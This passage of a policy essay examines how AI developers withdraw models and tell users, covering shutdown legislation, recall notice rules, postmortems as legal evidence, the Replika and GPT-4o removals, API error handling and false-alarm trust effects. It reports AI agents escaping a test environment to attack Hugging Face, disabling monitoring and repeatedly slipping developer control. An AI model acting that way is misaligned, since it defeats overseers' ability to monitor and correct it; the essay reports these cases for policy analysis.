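The sponsors define a covered incident as one in which a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides its actions from a monitor, escapes control, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, ranging from slowing the system to rolling it back or shutting it down.

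The company would then have to notify each operator and user, as far as practicable, about the order and how it might affect them. This is the clearest duty to tell users about an emergency shutdown in any of these AI laws and proposals, but it is incomplete because the company would not have to explain why the order was issued. The Secretary would have to explain the decision to Congress, and nonpublic information that the company submitted would be exempt from freedom of information laws.

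The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also appeal to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. These rules are better than the export control directive that stopped Fable 5, because they at least define an incident and allow an appeal. But the Secretary would decide requests to reconsider his or her own order, and users could not appeal.

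The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the company could argue that the attack was not a covered incident, even though the agents had left the test environment. The sponsors could fix this by excluding only incidents that stay inside the test environment.

### What a recall notice may say

AI reporting laws contain few rules on how companies word notices to customers, while product recall law is much more specific. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 13, 2024, requires companies to contact all the affected consumers they can identify. Under Article 36, a written recall notice must include the headline "Product safety recall", a clear description of the product and its hazard, an instruction to stop using the product immediately, the remedy on offer, and a free telephone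 number or online service for questions.

Article 36 also bars wording that may make the risk seem smaller, such as "voluntary", "precautionary", "discretionary" or "in rare situations", or a statement that nobody has reported an accident. Such wording can be true, but legislators banned it because a reader may then decide to keep using the product.

US rules vary by product. Under the Food and Drug Administration's guidelines, food and drug recall notices should be brief, explain the hazard and leave out promotional material or anything else that detracts from the message, but companies still routinely announce a "voluntary recall". Carmakers must tell the federal road safety agency about a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. In their letters to owners, they may not suggest that there is no defect or that it is unrelated to safety.

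Suppose that a chatbot has given some users dangerous drug doses, and its developer drafts this notice:

> As a precaution, we have voluntarily paused medicine answers in our assistant. In rare cases, answers may have been inaccurate. We are not aware of any injuries.

Under rules like Article 36, the developer would have to write something closer to this:

> Product safety recall: medicine answers from our assistant, May 3 to May 6. Some answers gave doses high enough to cause serious harm. Do not use any dose it gave you on those days. If you have already taken one, call a doctor or poison control centre now. You can ask us questions for free through the help button.

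The second notice is better because a user who reads only half of it still learns what to do. Several real notices would have needed similar changes. Microsoft told Bing users in 2023 that most people would never see the chatbot's strange replies, the sort of reassurance that Article 36 discourages. Meta did not describe any hazard in its notice about Galactica.

Copying the whole rule would be a mistake, though. A carmaker usually recalls a part after finding the defect, while an AI developer may have to withdraw a model before it knows whether the danger is real. Calling such a withdrawal "precautionary" is accurate, and a notice that described a confirmed hazard would mislead people. Until the developer confirms the hazard, a good rule for AI would require it to say what it suspects and what it has not yet checked. After that, the rule would ban soothing words.

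Some recall rules already apply to software. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 driverless cars to change software that had responded wrongly after a collision, and the next month Tesla recalled about two million cars to update its Autopilot driver-assistance system. Tesla delivered the update remotely, so a recall need not involve returning the product. US makers of medical devices, including software that counts as a device, generally have ten working days to report a correction made to reduce a health risk.

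The EU regulation defines a product as an "item" and doesn't specify whether that includes software sold on its own. It clearly covers a talking toy whose AI starts giving children dangerous advice, but it is debatable whether it covers an ordinary chatbot app that uses the same model.

### When an explanation becomes evidence

A company's lawyers may worry less about these rules than about a plaintiff using the postmortem as evidence in court. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of unfair business practices and of being a public nuisance, and wants a judge to order it to change its ways and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. The title page of the California Attorney General's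 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, not SB 53, so the state's narrow reporting duty did not prevent it from suing over the same attack.

Bonta cites OpenAI's admission to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, its public report that agents had disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer could conclude from this that OpenAI should have published less.

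But Bonta also attacks OpenAI for what it withheld. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. His claim that OpenAI misled people depends heavily on its earlier assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. If those assurances were false, they probably did OpenAI more legal harm than its later candour. No court has ruled on any of this yet. OpenAI responded that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, and that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it, including publishing technical and independent reports.

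The law of evidence offers developers some protection. In US federal courts, a plaintiff generally can't use a later repair to prove that the company was negligent, because companies might otherwise leave dangerous products unrepaired. California has a similar rule. A rollback may well qualify as such a repair, but courts have often treated the investigation of a failure as separate from the repair, so a postmortem is less likely to be protected. California also keeps expressions of sympathy after an accident, which may include "we are sorry that you were hurt," from being used to prove liability. This rule doesn't cover an admission of fault made along with them, such as "we skipped the test."

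People who want to protect postmortems argue that if engineers' notes can lose the company a lawsuit, engineers will stop writing down what went wrong, and other developers won't be able to learn from the failure. Aviation shows that protection can work. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident out of damages suits, although its investigators' factual reports can be used. Hospitals have a comparable privilege for material they prepare for patient safety organisations, but it does not cover the patient's original medical record.

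The case against protection is that people harmed by a model may have no other way to find out why, because only the developer has the logs, test results and internal warnings. The developer could put the most damaging facts into a protected document to keep them from a jury. OpenAI is already accused of withholding information from the attorney general, and a broad privilege would have given it another reason to refuse. Developers have also published detailed postmortems without such protection, as OpenAI did over GPT-4o and Anthropic over Claude Code. Fear of lawsuits evidently does not always stop them, though nobody knows how many more they would have published with a privilege.

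A narrow privilege seems worth trying. It would cover engineers' opinions about why a failure happened and what might have prevented it, but only if the company reported the incident on time. It would not cover logs, test results, the timeline or anything the company told its users. OpenAI's engineers could then write frankly that they should have noticed the attack sooner, without preventing Bonta from proving when they noticed it.

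## What do users and business customers need when a model disappears?

When an AI model disappears, people lose different things, so a single public post will probably be too technical for some of them and too vague for others. A product recall, by contrast, can use one standard notice because nearly every owner needs to be told to stop using the product.

| Who | What they may have lost | What they need to know | Where to tell them |
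|---|---|---|---|
| People attached to the model | A companion or a source of comfort | Whether it will return, and what happens to old conversations | In the app, before they meet the replacement |
| Businesses that build on it | Working software, and the testing they did on that model | The exact model, the time, a substitute | Error messages, status page, email to engineers |
| People harmed by its earlier answers | Health, money or time, perhaps without knowing it | Which answers were wrong and what to do now | A direct message, or the business that served them |

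### People attached to a model

Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion, and subscribers could have erotic conversations with theirs. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning. Companions that had joined in now replied "let's change the subject".

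For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people on Replika forums on Reddit that January and February. They used software to classify each post's mood and searched the posts for words connected with mental health problems or refunds.

| Measure | Before the removal | After |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 3,072 | 9,721 |
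| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts suggesting mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The forums showed no similar change in mood in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled sad, and found that 60 of the posts linked the sadness to changes in the companion. But upset people post more, and a phrase such as "I feel alone" is not a diagnosis, so these counts can't show how many users became ill. The comparison may even understate the reaction. According to *replika your money or your wife* (giovanh, 2023), Replika had begun filtering conversations in January, so some of the "before" posts came after the first changes.

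Users did not know why the feature had been removed or whether it would return. On February 12 the founder, Eugenia Kuyda, wrote that the filters were "here to stay". On March 24 the company let everyone who had joined before February 1 switch back. Some users may have cancelled subscriptions or grieved for weeks because of a statement the company went back on less than six weeks later. Meanwhile, the forum's moderators were posting links to suicide prevention hotlines, which the company could have put in its own notice.

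De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the option to return to the old version helps users. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that either made their companion cold or changed nothing. Half of each group also read that they could switch back. When the companion turned cold, this offer lowered mourning from 51 to 39 on a 100-point scale. When nothing had changed, it raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. Developers should therefore avoid reassuring users whose model has not changed.

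These were reactions to an imagined update, and a developer can't bring back a dangerous model. But it can let people read and download their old conversations, and tell them honestly whether the model might return. Praising the replacement may not help much. In another of the experiments, with 302 users, a companion that changed only by understanding language better still produced more mourning than an unchanged one (21 against 14).

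### GPT-4o leaves twice

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, as it launched GPT-5. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that users got no transition period. Once an account received GPT-5, the older models disappeared and old conversations opened in GPT-5. On August 8, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers, and all paying users had it by August 12. He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reports that Altman admitted OpenAI had botched the launch.

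On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users only fifteen days' notice. GitHub (2026) gave users of its Copilot coding assistant a month's notice before removing six models that September, and suggested an alternative to each.

OpenAI's main reasons were that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage makes the group sound smaller than it was. Free users had not regained access to the model in August, so its share among people who could choose it was presumably higher, and even 0.1 percent of hundreds of millions of users could be hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would "feel frustrating for some users", but for some it was much worse than that. Small (2026), in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT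 Model*, mentions a petition with more than 21,000 signatures and a woman who told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13 percent described depending on it, for instance for work. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28 percent complained about users' rights, compared with 15 percent of the others. The figure was 52 percent for posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", but there were only 31 of those.

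Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts about the protest over eight months. Of the posts that demanded something specific, 46 percent asked OpenAI to explain itself, respond to users or take responsibility, and 42 percent asked it to keep or restore the model. A developer that can't restore a model could therefore still meet one of the protesters' two main demands. The gap between the two figures is too small to rely on, because Wu had GPT-4o mini sort the posts and has so far checked its sorting only for people's reasons, not their demands.

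OpenAI had no emergency in either case, so the protests are an imperfect guide to how users would react in one. The August removal shows how people react when a model vanishes overnight, but it was a business decision that OpenAI could reverse within days. Users might accept the same loss more readily if they believed the model was dangerous. The February retirement suggests that notice alone doesn't prevent anger, since Wu found more posts then than in August. By then, though, the protesters were already organised and the loss was final. Both studies cover only people who posted under a protest hashtag, and the posts Lai studied came from just 381 accounts.

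### Businesses that build on a model

A business usually requests a model by name through an API. Some names always point to the newest version, while others identify a dated snapshot that stays the same. Choosing a dated snapshot, known as version pinning, protects a business from changes it has not tested.

Pinning works only if the developer publishes the right snapshot. In March 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT's then-current version of GPT-4o available in the API as "chatgpt-4o-latest" and said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model. According to Wu, OpenAI removed "chatgpt-4o-latest" on February 17, 2026 and still had not published a matching snapshot months later. The newest snapshot was from November 2024. OpenAI had announced this removal separately, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported. But OpenAI wrote in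 its January 29 notice that the API had "no changes at this time", so a developer who read only that notice could have been surprised by the removal less than three weeks later.

Pinning does not help when a developer withdraws the pinned version itself. The business then needs a fallback model that it has already tested and an error message that triggers its software to switch.

Suppose an insurer's program was sending one claim a minute to Fable 5 on the evening the US government's order took effect. It would have received the same error that Willison (2026) recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* when his test script lost access. The error had code 404 and a message that said Fable 5 was not available, recommended Opus 4.8 and linked to Anthropic's statement. An engineer would have understood the message at once, but a program usually acts on the code,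 and 404 can also mean that the model's name is misspelled.

The same insurer could have had a worse evening if it had bought access through another company.

| Route to Fable 5 | Error | Likely effect on a program |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | 404, not available, use Opus 4.8 | Stops, and may report a wrong name |
| A reseller using Amazon's Bedrock service | 500, unexpected error, try again | Keeps trying |
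| LLM Gateway, a service that passes requests to many models | 410, deactivated | Stops, and can switch models |

The second row comes from *claude-fable-5 supply paused* (2026), a notice from the reseller APIYI, whose software had tried each request three times before stopping. If it retried the same way, the insurer's program would have sent 3,000 requests that could not succeed for its 1,000 waiting claims, and its engineers would have been looking for a temporary fault. Amazon had given the real reason in the status notice that IsDown copied, but a program that receives error 500 doesn't check a status page.

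LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* describes the clearest error code but gives the most confusing reason for the suspension. The company blamed a "usage-policy matter" with Anthropic, which sounds as though someone had broken Anthropic's rules. Developers could reduce this confusion by sending every reseller a short explanation to copy. GitHub communicated the suspension well. On June 12 it told Copilot users that Fable 5 was suspended, named the Claude models that still worked, apologised, and linked to Anthropic's statement.

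Customers who use a model through another company's product can have problems even when they know why the model was withdrawn. *Duo* (2026), an incident report from the software company GitLab, says that everyone who selected Fable 5 in the company's chat tool got an error. They could switch to another model manually, but the errors continued until GitLab changed its software.

A better error message would give programs separate fields for whether the model has been withdrawn, whether the withdrawal is temporary, the exact name of a substitute, and the address for updates. Fable 5 already does something similar for single requests. When a safeguard blocks a request, the response includes the label "refusal" and the category of restriction, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*.

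Anthropic could have kept the insurer's claims system running by silently sending its claims to Opus 4.8. That would suit a program that drafts emails, but an insurer may have tested its system on only the original model and need to check Opus 4.8 before relying on it. An error message that names a substitute lets the customer decide whether to switch. If the customer switches automatically, its software should record which model handled each claim.

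Resellers may also restore access later than the developer does, or less smoothly. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* reports that three attempts at the same request after the model's return all failed with an internal error. A restoration notice should list the partners whose services are working again.

Many cloud contracts also provide service credits, which are discounts on a later bill if the service is unavailable for too long. They suit a short outage better than a withdrawal. For an insurer that spends $10,000 a month, a 10 percent credit is $1,000, which would pay for very little of the work of testing a new model. Contracts also often excuse failures outside the provider's control, and a provider could argue that this includes a withdrawal ordered by a government. Customers need to know whether the credit applies, whether they have to claim it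 and what happens to money they have paid in advance. Anthropic's reset of usage limits after the Claude Code faults was simpler because nobody had to ask for it.

### People already harmed

An error message in June won't reach someone who asked a chatbot about a medicine in May and never came back. If the developer has that person's email address, it can write to them. If the person used another company's product, only that company may know who they are, so the developer has to give the company the affected times and request numbers. The developer still needs a public notice to reach people without accounts and those who never used the model, such as a patient whose relative asked the question.

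The developer can first narrow the search for affected users by model version and time, without anyone reading a conversation. Finding the people who received a particular kind of bad advice is harder and more intrusive, and it is impossible if the conversations have been deleted. Suppose 200,000 people used a faulty version and 500 of them were told a wrong drug dose. If a search found 95 percent of those 500 and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the other users, the developer would email 4,465 people. Almost nine in ten of them would not have been told a wrong dose, and 25 people who were would get no email. The developer should therefore write that an answer "may" be wrong, and should not treat the emails as a substitute for the public warning.

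Past users should hear about specific faulty advice if it could still hurt them or they can still act on the correction. This includes a wrong dose, an error in a tax return or a security hole in code they are running, but not a poor film recommendation. People who have already been injured may need the information for treatment or a legal claim. The notification email should not repeat the user's question, because a partner or employer might read it. It can give the date of the conversation and ask the user to sign in to see the answer and the correction.

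GPT-4o is a harder case. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. It presents the retirement as a response to those harms, but OpenAI's notice neither gives that reason nor mentions the lawsuits. If the allegations are right, the harm came from long conversations, and there may be no single wrong answer to correct.

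OpenAI had acknowledged part of the problem in an earlier post, which Willison quoted in August 2025, writing that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". People who had made serious decisions on the model's encouragement needed to be told this directly and advised to discuss those decisions with someone they trust. Such a message could also frighten or humiliate a vulnerable reader, so clinicians should help write it, and it should explain how to reach a person.

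### Advance warning or immediate action

Notice gives businesses time to switch and users attached to the model time to prepare. One of the people Lai quotes wished for "a chance to say goodbye". But notice also leaves everyone exposed to the danger for longer. If a model gives 20 dangerous answers an hour, a day's notice means about 480 more of them. If the danger is that attackers can misuse the model, notice also gives them a reason to act before it is withdrawn.

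If either kind of danger is serious, the developer should act first and then give people what it can, such as access to their old conversations and a tested substitute. If the fault affects only one function, the developer can pause just that function. This may still upset users who are attached to the model. Some Replika users felt that their companion's whole personality had changed after the app removed one function.

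When the danger is emotional dependence, a sudden cutoff could hurt the people it is meant to protect. The developer could instead close the model to new users at once and let existing users keep it for another week or two, with human support. This delay is risky because existing users are the most exposed to the model. It would be hard to defend for someone already in crisis, and the developer might have to move that person to another model immediately.

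The Italian order concerned Italians' data, so Replika could probably have acted in Italy at once and given adults elsewhere a few days' warning. But minors in other countries might have been able to reach the same content, so the company would have needed working age checks first.

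## Do repeated withdrawals weaken trust in the next one?

A developer that withdraws a model before knowing whether a danger is real will often find that it wasn't, even if the decision was sound. Suppose a withdrawal causes 1 unit of harm and, if the danger is real, prevents 20. Withdrawing then prevents more harm than it causes, on average, whenever the probability that the danger is real is above 5 percent. Of the withdrawals made at exactly 5 percent, 19 in 20 will look unnecessary afterwards.

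| Loss if the danger is real | Withdraw if the probability is above | Unnecessary withdrawals at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 4 in 5 |
| 20 | 5% | 19 in 20 |
| 100 | 1% | 99 in 100 |

A developer's whole record should look better than this, because some dangers will be well above the threshold. If the danger has a 5 percent chance of being real in half its withdrawals and a 45 percent chance in the other half, three in four withdrawals will prove unnecessary on average. But luck can strongly affect the record when there are few cases. A developer that withdrew models 20 times at 5 percent, and estimated the odds correctly each time, would still have a 36 percent chance of never finding a real danger.

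Outsiders who see 20 false alarms can't distinguish this developer from one that panics easily or one that uses safety as an excuse to save computing power. If it has published its rule for withdrawing models beforehand, they can judge each decision by what the developer knew at the time. If it publishes its findings afterwards, they can check whether its risk estimates are accurate. Suppose it estimates a 5 percent chance of real danger for each of 100 withdrawals. If those estimates were right, all 100 would be false alarms only 0.6 percent of the time, so people who saw that record could fairly conclude that the developer exaggerates. No single company is likely to withdraw that many models, so this check would work better if companies pooled their records.

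Nobody can reliably distinguish a 3 percent chance from a 7 percent chance for a danger that has never occurred. A usable rule would therefore specify the evidence that triggers a withdrawal. For example, a developer could promise to suspend a model if two independent testers reproduce a jailbreak that gives a novice a working attack, even if nobody has used it yet. Customers could read the promise in advance and later check whether the developer kept it. Anthropic could attach such a promise to a level of its jailbreak severity scale.

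### Crying wolf about tornadoes

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used this variation to study tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004. They estimated that, other things being equal, a tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher.

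This evidence is worrying because it concerns deaths, not just questionnaire answers. However, places with many false alarms may differ in ways the analysis did not account for. Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and short notice affected casualties by similar amounts, so forecasters could not save lives simply by waiting until they were surer.

LeClerc and Joslyn tested the same idea in a laboratory in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants used a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. They paid a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. People who received more false alarms trusted the advice less and followed it less often. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*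 reports 354 participants and describes the effect as moderate.

Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference in that experiment, but people who were told the probability of freezing followed the advice more often and made better decisions. A developer could similarly say that it thinks a flaw is probably harmless but is suspending the model while it checks. That notice would still be accurate if the flaw proved harmless.

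Newer surveys of how people respond to real warnings have conflicting results. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in US counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, although their perception of the false alarm rate did not match the actual rate. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's false alarm rate and how people responded. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

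A developer should therefore consider the damage to future warnings, but that damage alone should not decide whether to withdraw a model. Suppose that in the opening example each false alarm does a further 1 unit of harm, as much as the withdrawal itself. Withdrawing is then worthwhile when 20p is greater than 1 + (1 − p), which means when p is above about 9.5 percent. This threshold is almost double the original, but about nine in ten withdrawals at the threshold would still turn out to be unnecessary.

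A tornado warning works only if people act on it, whereas a developer can withdraw a hosted model without its users' agreement. Users who have lost patience can still move to a rival with weaker safeguards or campaign for the model's return. Open-weight models are much closer to the tornado case, since the developer can only ask people to stop using their copies.

### When regulators paused vaccines

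Vaccine pauses resemble withdrawals more closely, because an authority takes away something people want and later asks them to accept it again. In March 2021 many European governments suspended AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine after reports of rare blood clots. Most resumed after the European Medicines Agency said on March 18 that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. US agencies paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for a similar reason on April 13 and lifted the pause ten days later. The clots were a real side effect, so the pauses were not strictly false alarms, but the danger to any one person was very small.

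Both vaccines lost much of their reputation for safety. The table shows the share of people who considered each one safe. All the figures come from YouGov, and the European ones are from its *Perceived safety drops substantially in France, Germany, Spain and Italy*.

| Vaccine and country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson, United States | 52% | 37% |
| AstraZeneca, Italy | 54% | 36% |
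| AstraZeneca, Spain | 59% | 38% |
| AstraZeneca, Britain | 81% | 77% |

Britain never suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine. The United States did pause the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and by mid-May, more than two weeks after the pause ended, confidence in it had recovered only to 45 percent. SurveyMonkey's *Poll* found an even steeper fall in willingness to take it. Among women aged 18 to 48 who were willing to get vaccinated, the share who would accept the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell from 46 percent in the week before the pause to 17 percent in the week after.

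Most Americans did not extend these doubts to other vaccines. YouGov found no significant change in opinions of the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines. Northwestern's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J and J vaccine pause* (2021) found, in a survey of more than 18,750 people, no harm to attitudes toward vaccination in general. COVID States' *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use* reports that even people interviewed both before and after the pause became slightly less hesitant, largely because some had got vaccinated in between.

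*Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) used a Census Bureau survey and likewise found no change in the overall trend. But people who were already hesitant became more worried about safety and effectiveness.

Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, help explain why. They told survey participants about the clots and the pause, then asked how this affected them.

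| Response to the pause | Trusted the health agency CDC | Did not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Less willing to take a different Covid-19 vaccine | 22.4% | 63.8% |
| More trust in the safety system | 46.6% | 19.1% |
| Less trust in the safety system | 13.3% | 51.6% |

The same pause reassured many people who trusted the agency and alarmed most of those who didn't. Salmon and colleagues asked people to report how their own minds had changed, which people do badly, and distrustful people may have been looking for another reason to refuse. A developer should still expect something similar. Customers who think the developer is honest may see a withdrawal as proof that its monitoring works, while those who don't may see it as proof that its models are unsafe.

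One result conflicts sharply with the reassuring American surveys. In *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, a Stanford undergraduate thesis, Kohler (2022) estimated that the pause reduced first doses by 1.2 million a week and left 11 million fewer Americans vaccinated by mid-June. He used data on actual vaccinations, which are stronger evidence than stated intentions. But his estimate depends on a model of how many people would have been vaccinated without the pause. The most eager had already had their first dose by then, so he probably attributed some of the natural slowdown to the pause.

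The European results also conflict, partly because researchers measured different things. Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt (2021) used daily surveys from eight countries in *Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance*. Overall, acceptance of Covid-19 vaccines fell by 8 percentage points after March 10, the day before the first full suspensions. It fell by 11 points in the countries that suspended the vaccine that week and hardly changed in the others. The baseline was a single day, with perhaps 70 people per country, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

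*Information and vaccine hesitancy* (Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues, 2022) compared countries that suspended the vaccine with countries that did not and found that suspension raised hesitancy by 6.8 points. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) estimated the increase at 4 points, mostly in the first week and nearly all among people with little trust in science. *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions* (de Vries, Claassen and colleagues, 2022) found no change in willingness to get vaccinated in the Netherlands, though trust in the government's campaign fell by 0.2 on a five-point scale.

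*The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared 19 countries that paused the vaccine with 9 that did not. First-dose uptake of any Covid-19 vaccine differed by about half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. The scare may have faded by the time people's turn came. Vaccines were also scarce that spring, so when a worried person refused a dose, somebody else could take it. Jain and Lorgelly allowed for each country's supply, but total uptake could still hide the fact that some people had become less willing to be vaccinated. Usage of a popular AI model with a waiting list could hide lost trust in the same way.

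None of this research followed people through a long series of pauses. The closest evidence is a second result from Petersen and colleagues. Four countries suspended the vaccine a few days after the first suspensions abroad, and acceptance there was a further 7 points lower afterward. The second piece of bad news therefore reduced acceptance further, although acceptance had begun to recover by April.

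An outside authority may be able to speed up that recovery. Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden (2022), in *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?*, compared survey answers from people in and around Luxembourg shortly before and after the European Medicines Agency's statement. Willingness to get vaccinated rose by almost 50 points. That is implausibly large, and the main estimate rests on only about 130 answers, so the true effect could be roughly 20 to 80 points. Governments also brought the vaccine back within hours, so Albanese and colleagues could not separate the effect of the agency's statement from that of the governments' actions. An AI developer that vouches for its own repaired model lacks the independence of the agency, which had neither made the vaccine nor ordered the suspensions.

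### Why investors may punish an early recall

Speaking up can lower a company's share price. Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009), in *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, studied recalls of American consumer products from 1996 to 2007. They used event studies, which compare a company's share price after an announcement with the price expected from the rest of the market. Companies that recalled products proactively lost more value than companies that delayed.

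Their explanation is that investors know less than the company does. If managers act before anyone forces them to, investors infer that the managers have seen something terrible and that losses will be large. A published withdrawal rule should weaken this inference. If a developer always suspends a model when two testers reproduce a certain kind of jailbreak, a suspension shows only that two testers have reproduced one.

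Later work makes the penalty for acting early look much less certain. *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (Eilert et al., 2017) found that investors punished carmakers for delaying recalls. Investors in China also seem to have reacted worse to passive recalls than to proactive ones, though the samples are small. *The Impact of Product Recall Announcements on Stock Market Reaction*, for example, relies on 29 announcements by listed Chinese companies.

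Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024), in *Product Recall*, reviewed the marketing research and found average losses ranging from 0.24 to 17.36 percent of a company's share price. Some studies found no significant loss, and one found a 6 percent gain. Nobody had yet pooled these results in a meta-analysis, and the research covers mainly American cars, food and consumer goods. It therefore can't be used to predict an AI developer's losses from a withdrawal, but it shows that managers have some reason to fear one. Astvansh and colleagues suggest that managers under pressure may hold back voluntary recalls to avoid looking incompetent.

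Companies reportedly tend to have fewer recalls in the period after a recall. This is encouraging if it means they learn from the failure, but they may also become more reluctant to announce the next one, and a count of recalls can't distinguish the two.

### Waymo's two freeway recalls

No public poll seems to have asked the same users about an AI model before and after its withdrawal, and developers have not published how many customers came back. Anthropic could count how many of the businesses that used Fable 5 on June 11 were using it a month after its return. That count would be an imperfect measure of trust, since some businesses would have stayed for lack of a better model, and others would have added a second supplier as a routine precaution.

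Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the most useful public record of repeated interventions by one AI developer, because US law requires it to file a recall for each safety defect. In June 2026 it recalled more than 3,800 cars after its cars drove into freeway work zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Some had passed signs saying the ramp was closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

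In November Waymo recalled its cars again, this time after they had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. It had no final repair ready, so it kept the cars off freeways (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). Waymo announced a second fault at the same time, which was that cars had failed to stay stopped when police signalled to them by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

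Both of Waymo's freeway recalls addressed real faults, and the second was for much the same mistake as the first. A repeat like this makes people doubt that a developer can fix problems, whereas a false alarm makes them doubt its judgment of danger. Waymo may have fixed one way of entering a closed lane and missed another, but a passenger would still see the same failure twice. Publishing a withdrawal threshold would not help with that.

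Waymo's wording in June probably weakened trust in its next withdrawal, in November. A spokesperson said the company had "identified an area of improvement regarding performance around freeway construction zones", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Few readers would guess from this that driverless cars had entered places where road crews might be working. Anyone who took the statement at face value had little reason to expect that Waymo would have to stop all freeway trips five months later.

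The word "recall" causes a different kind of confusion because it is used both for software updates that people will never notice and for real losses of service. ABC7 San Francisco reported in a headline that Waymo "pulls" the robotaxis, but the company was still running its service. People who see the same word used for both may stop paying attention to it. Developers can avoid this by saying in the first line whether customers have lost anything.

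Waymo's fleet grew by about 15 percent between the two recalls, from nearly 3,900 cars to 4,488, so the first recall evidently did not stop the company from expanding. That growth is weak evidence of whether riders trusted Waymo more or less. The filings let outsiders see that the cars were still entering closed roads, but outsiders would also need to know how many freeway miles the cars had driven to tell whether the problem had become rarer. After a withdrawal, AI developers could publish comparable figures, such as the number of confirmed failures and the number of requests the model had handled.

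### The temptation of a quiet fix

Suppose a candid withdrawal would cost a developer 3 units in lost sales and reputation, while a quiet fix would cost 0.5 for the engineering, plus 15 if somebody found out. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the quiet fix has an expected cost of 2, so a developer that cares only about its own interests will choose it. At 20 percent, the expected cost is 3.5, and the same developer will choose the candid withdrawal. The expected costs are equal at about 17 percent.

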